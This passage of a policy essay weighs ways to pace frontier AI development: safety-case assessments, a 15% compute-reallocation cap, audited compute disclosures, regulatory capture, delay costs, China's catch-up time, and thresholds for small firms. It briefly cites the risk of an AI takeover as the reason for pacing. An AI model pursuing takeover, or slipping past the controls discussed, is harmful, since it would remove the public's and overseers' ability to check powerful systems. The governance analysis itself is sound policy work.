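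By November the group's own blog had published an argument against relying on such assessments for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contestable judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. He also objects that the approach would slow development only when danger is close.

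In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of computing that goes into making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and propose using the year to set up something more lasting.

Their cap depends on companies reporting how they use their chips and on auditors checking the reports. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs such reports, even a waiting period with no rules about computing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If he is right, audited reports are a sensible first step even for people who disagree about later steps.

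### Capture, delay and small firms

Critics worry that companies will capture whatever body regulates them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Simple numerical rules offer some protection. An official who ignores a breach of a 15% cap is easier to catch than one who accepts a weak safety argument, and a hostile government would find it harder to use the cap against one company. But lobbyists can still influence the definitions, as Mowshowitz's worry about safety work suggests.

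One objection to delay is that slower AI could mean later cures. Another is that officials tend to be too cautious, because people blame them for a product that kills but rarely for one that arrives late. But Amodei says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through regulation. A 90-day wait for a better model is short by comparison, and faster drug approval might save more time than faster AI.

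The other concern is that China could catch up if American research slowed. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage is mainly about nine times as much computing power for AI, which slower research would not remove. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Both replies support a delay of months much better than one of many years, and Parrack's depends on export controls continuing to work.

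Rules with fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and half at a company with $10 million. Thresholds can remove most of this disadvantage for small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which costs on the order of $100 million. As training becomes more efficient, though, smaller companies will be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, and lawmakers will have to choose between extending the heaviest duties to these companies and leaving them exempt.

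### Which instruments work against an unknown danger

Tests for four named risks and reports of defined incidents work only if somebody anticipated the danger. Broad access for evaluators, waiting periods, limits on computing and investment in resilience do not depend on such foresight. Investment in resilience makes up half of the framework that Anthropic published in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

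A waiting period can reveal unknown dangers if people use the model in the meantime. Suppose a new model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses. A thousand tests have about a 1% chance of showing it. If customers use the model 100,000 times a day during a 60-day wait, it will happen about 60 times before the model helps to build its successor. But the company will learn little from the wait unless someone has to report those cases and an evaluator can ask what they have in common.

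Courts and incident reports work only for dangers that first appear in small ways. If the first serious accident cannot be undone, they come too late, and only limits on speed and the power to stop a model can help. These measures also have the greatest downside if the danger turns out not to exist.
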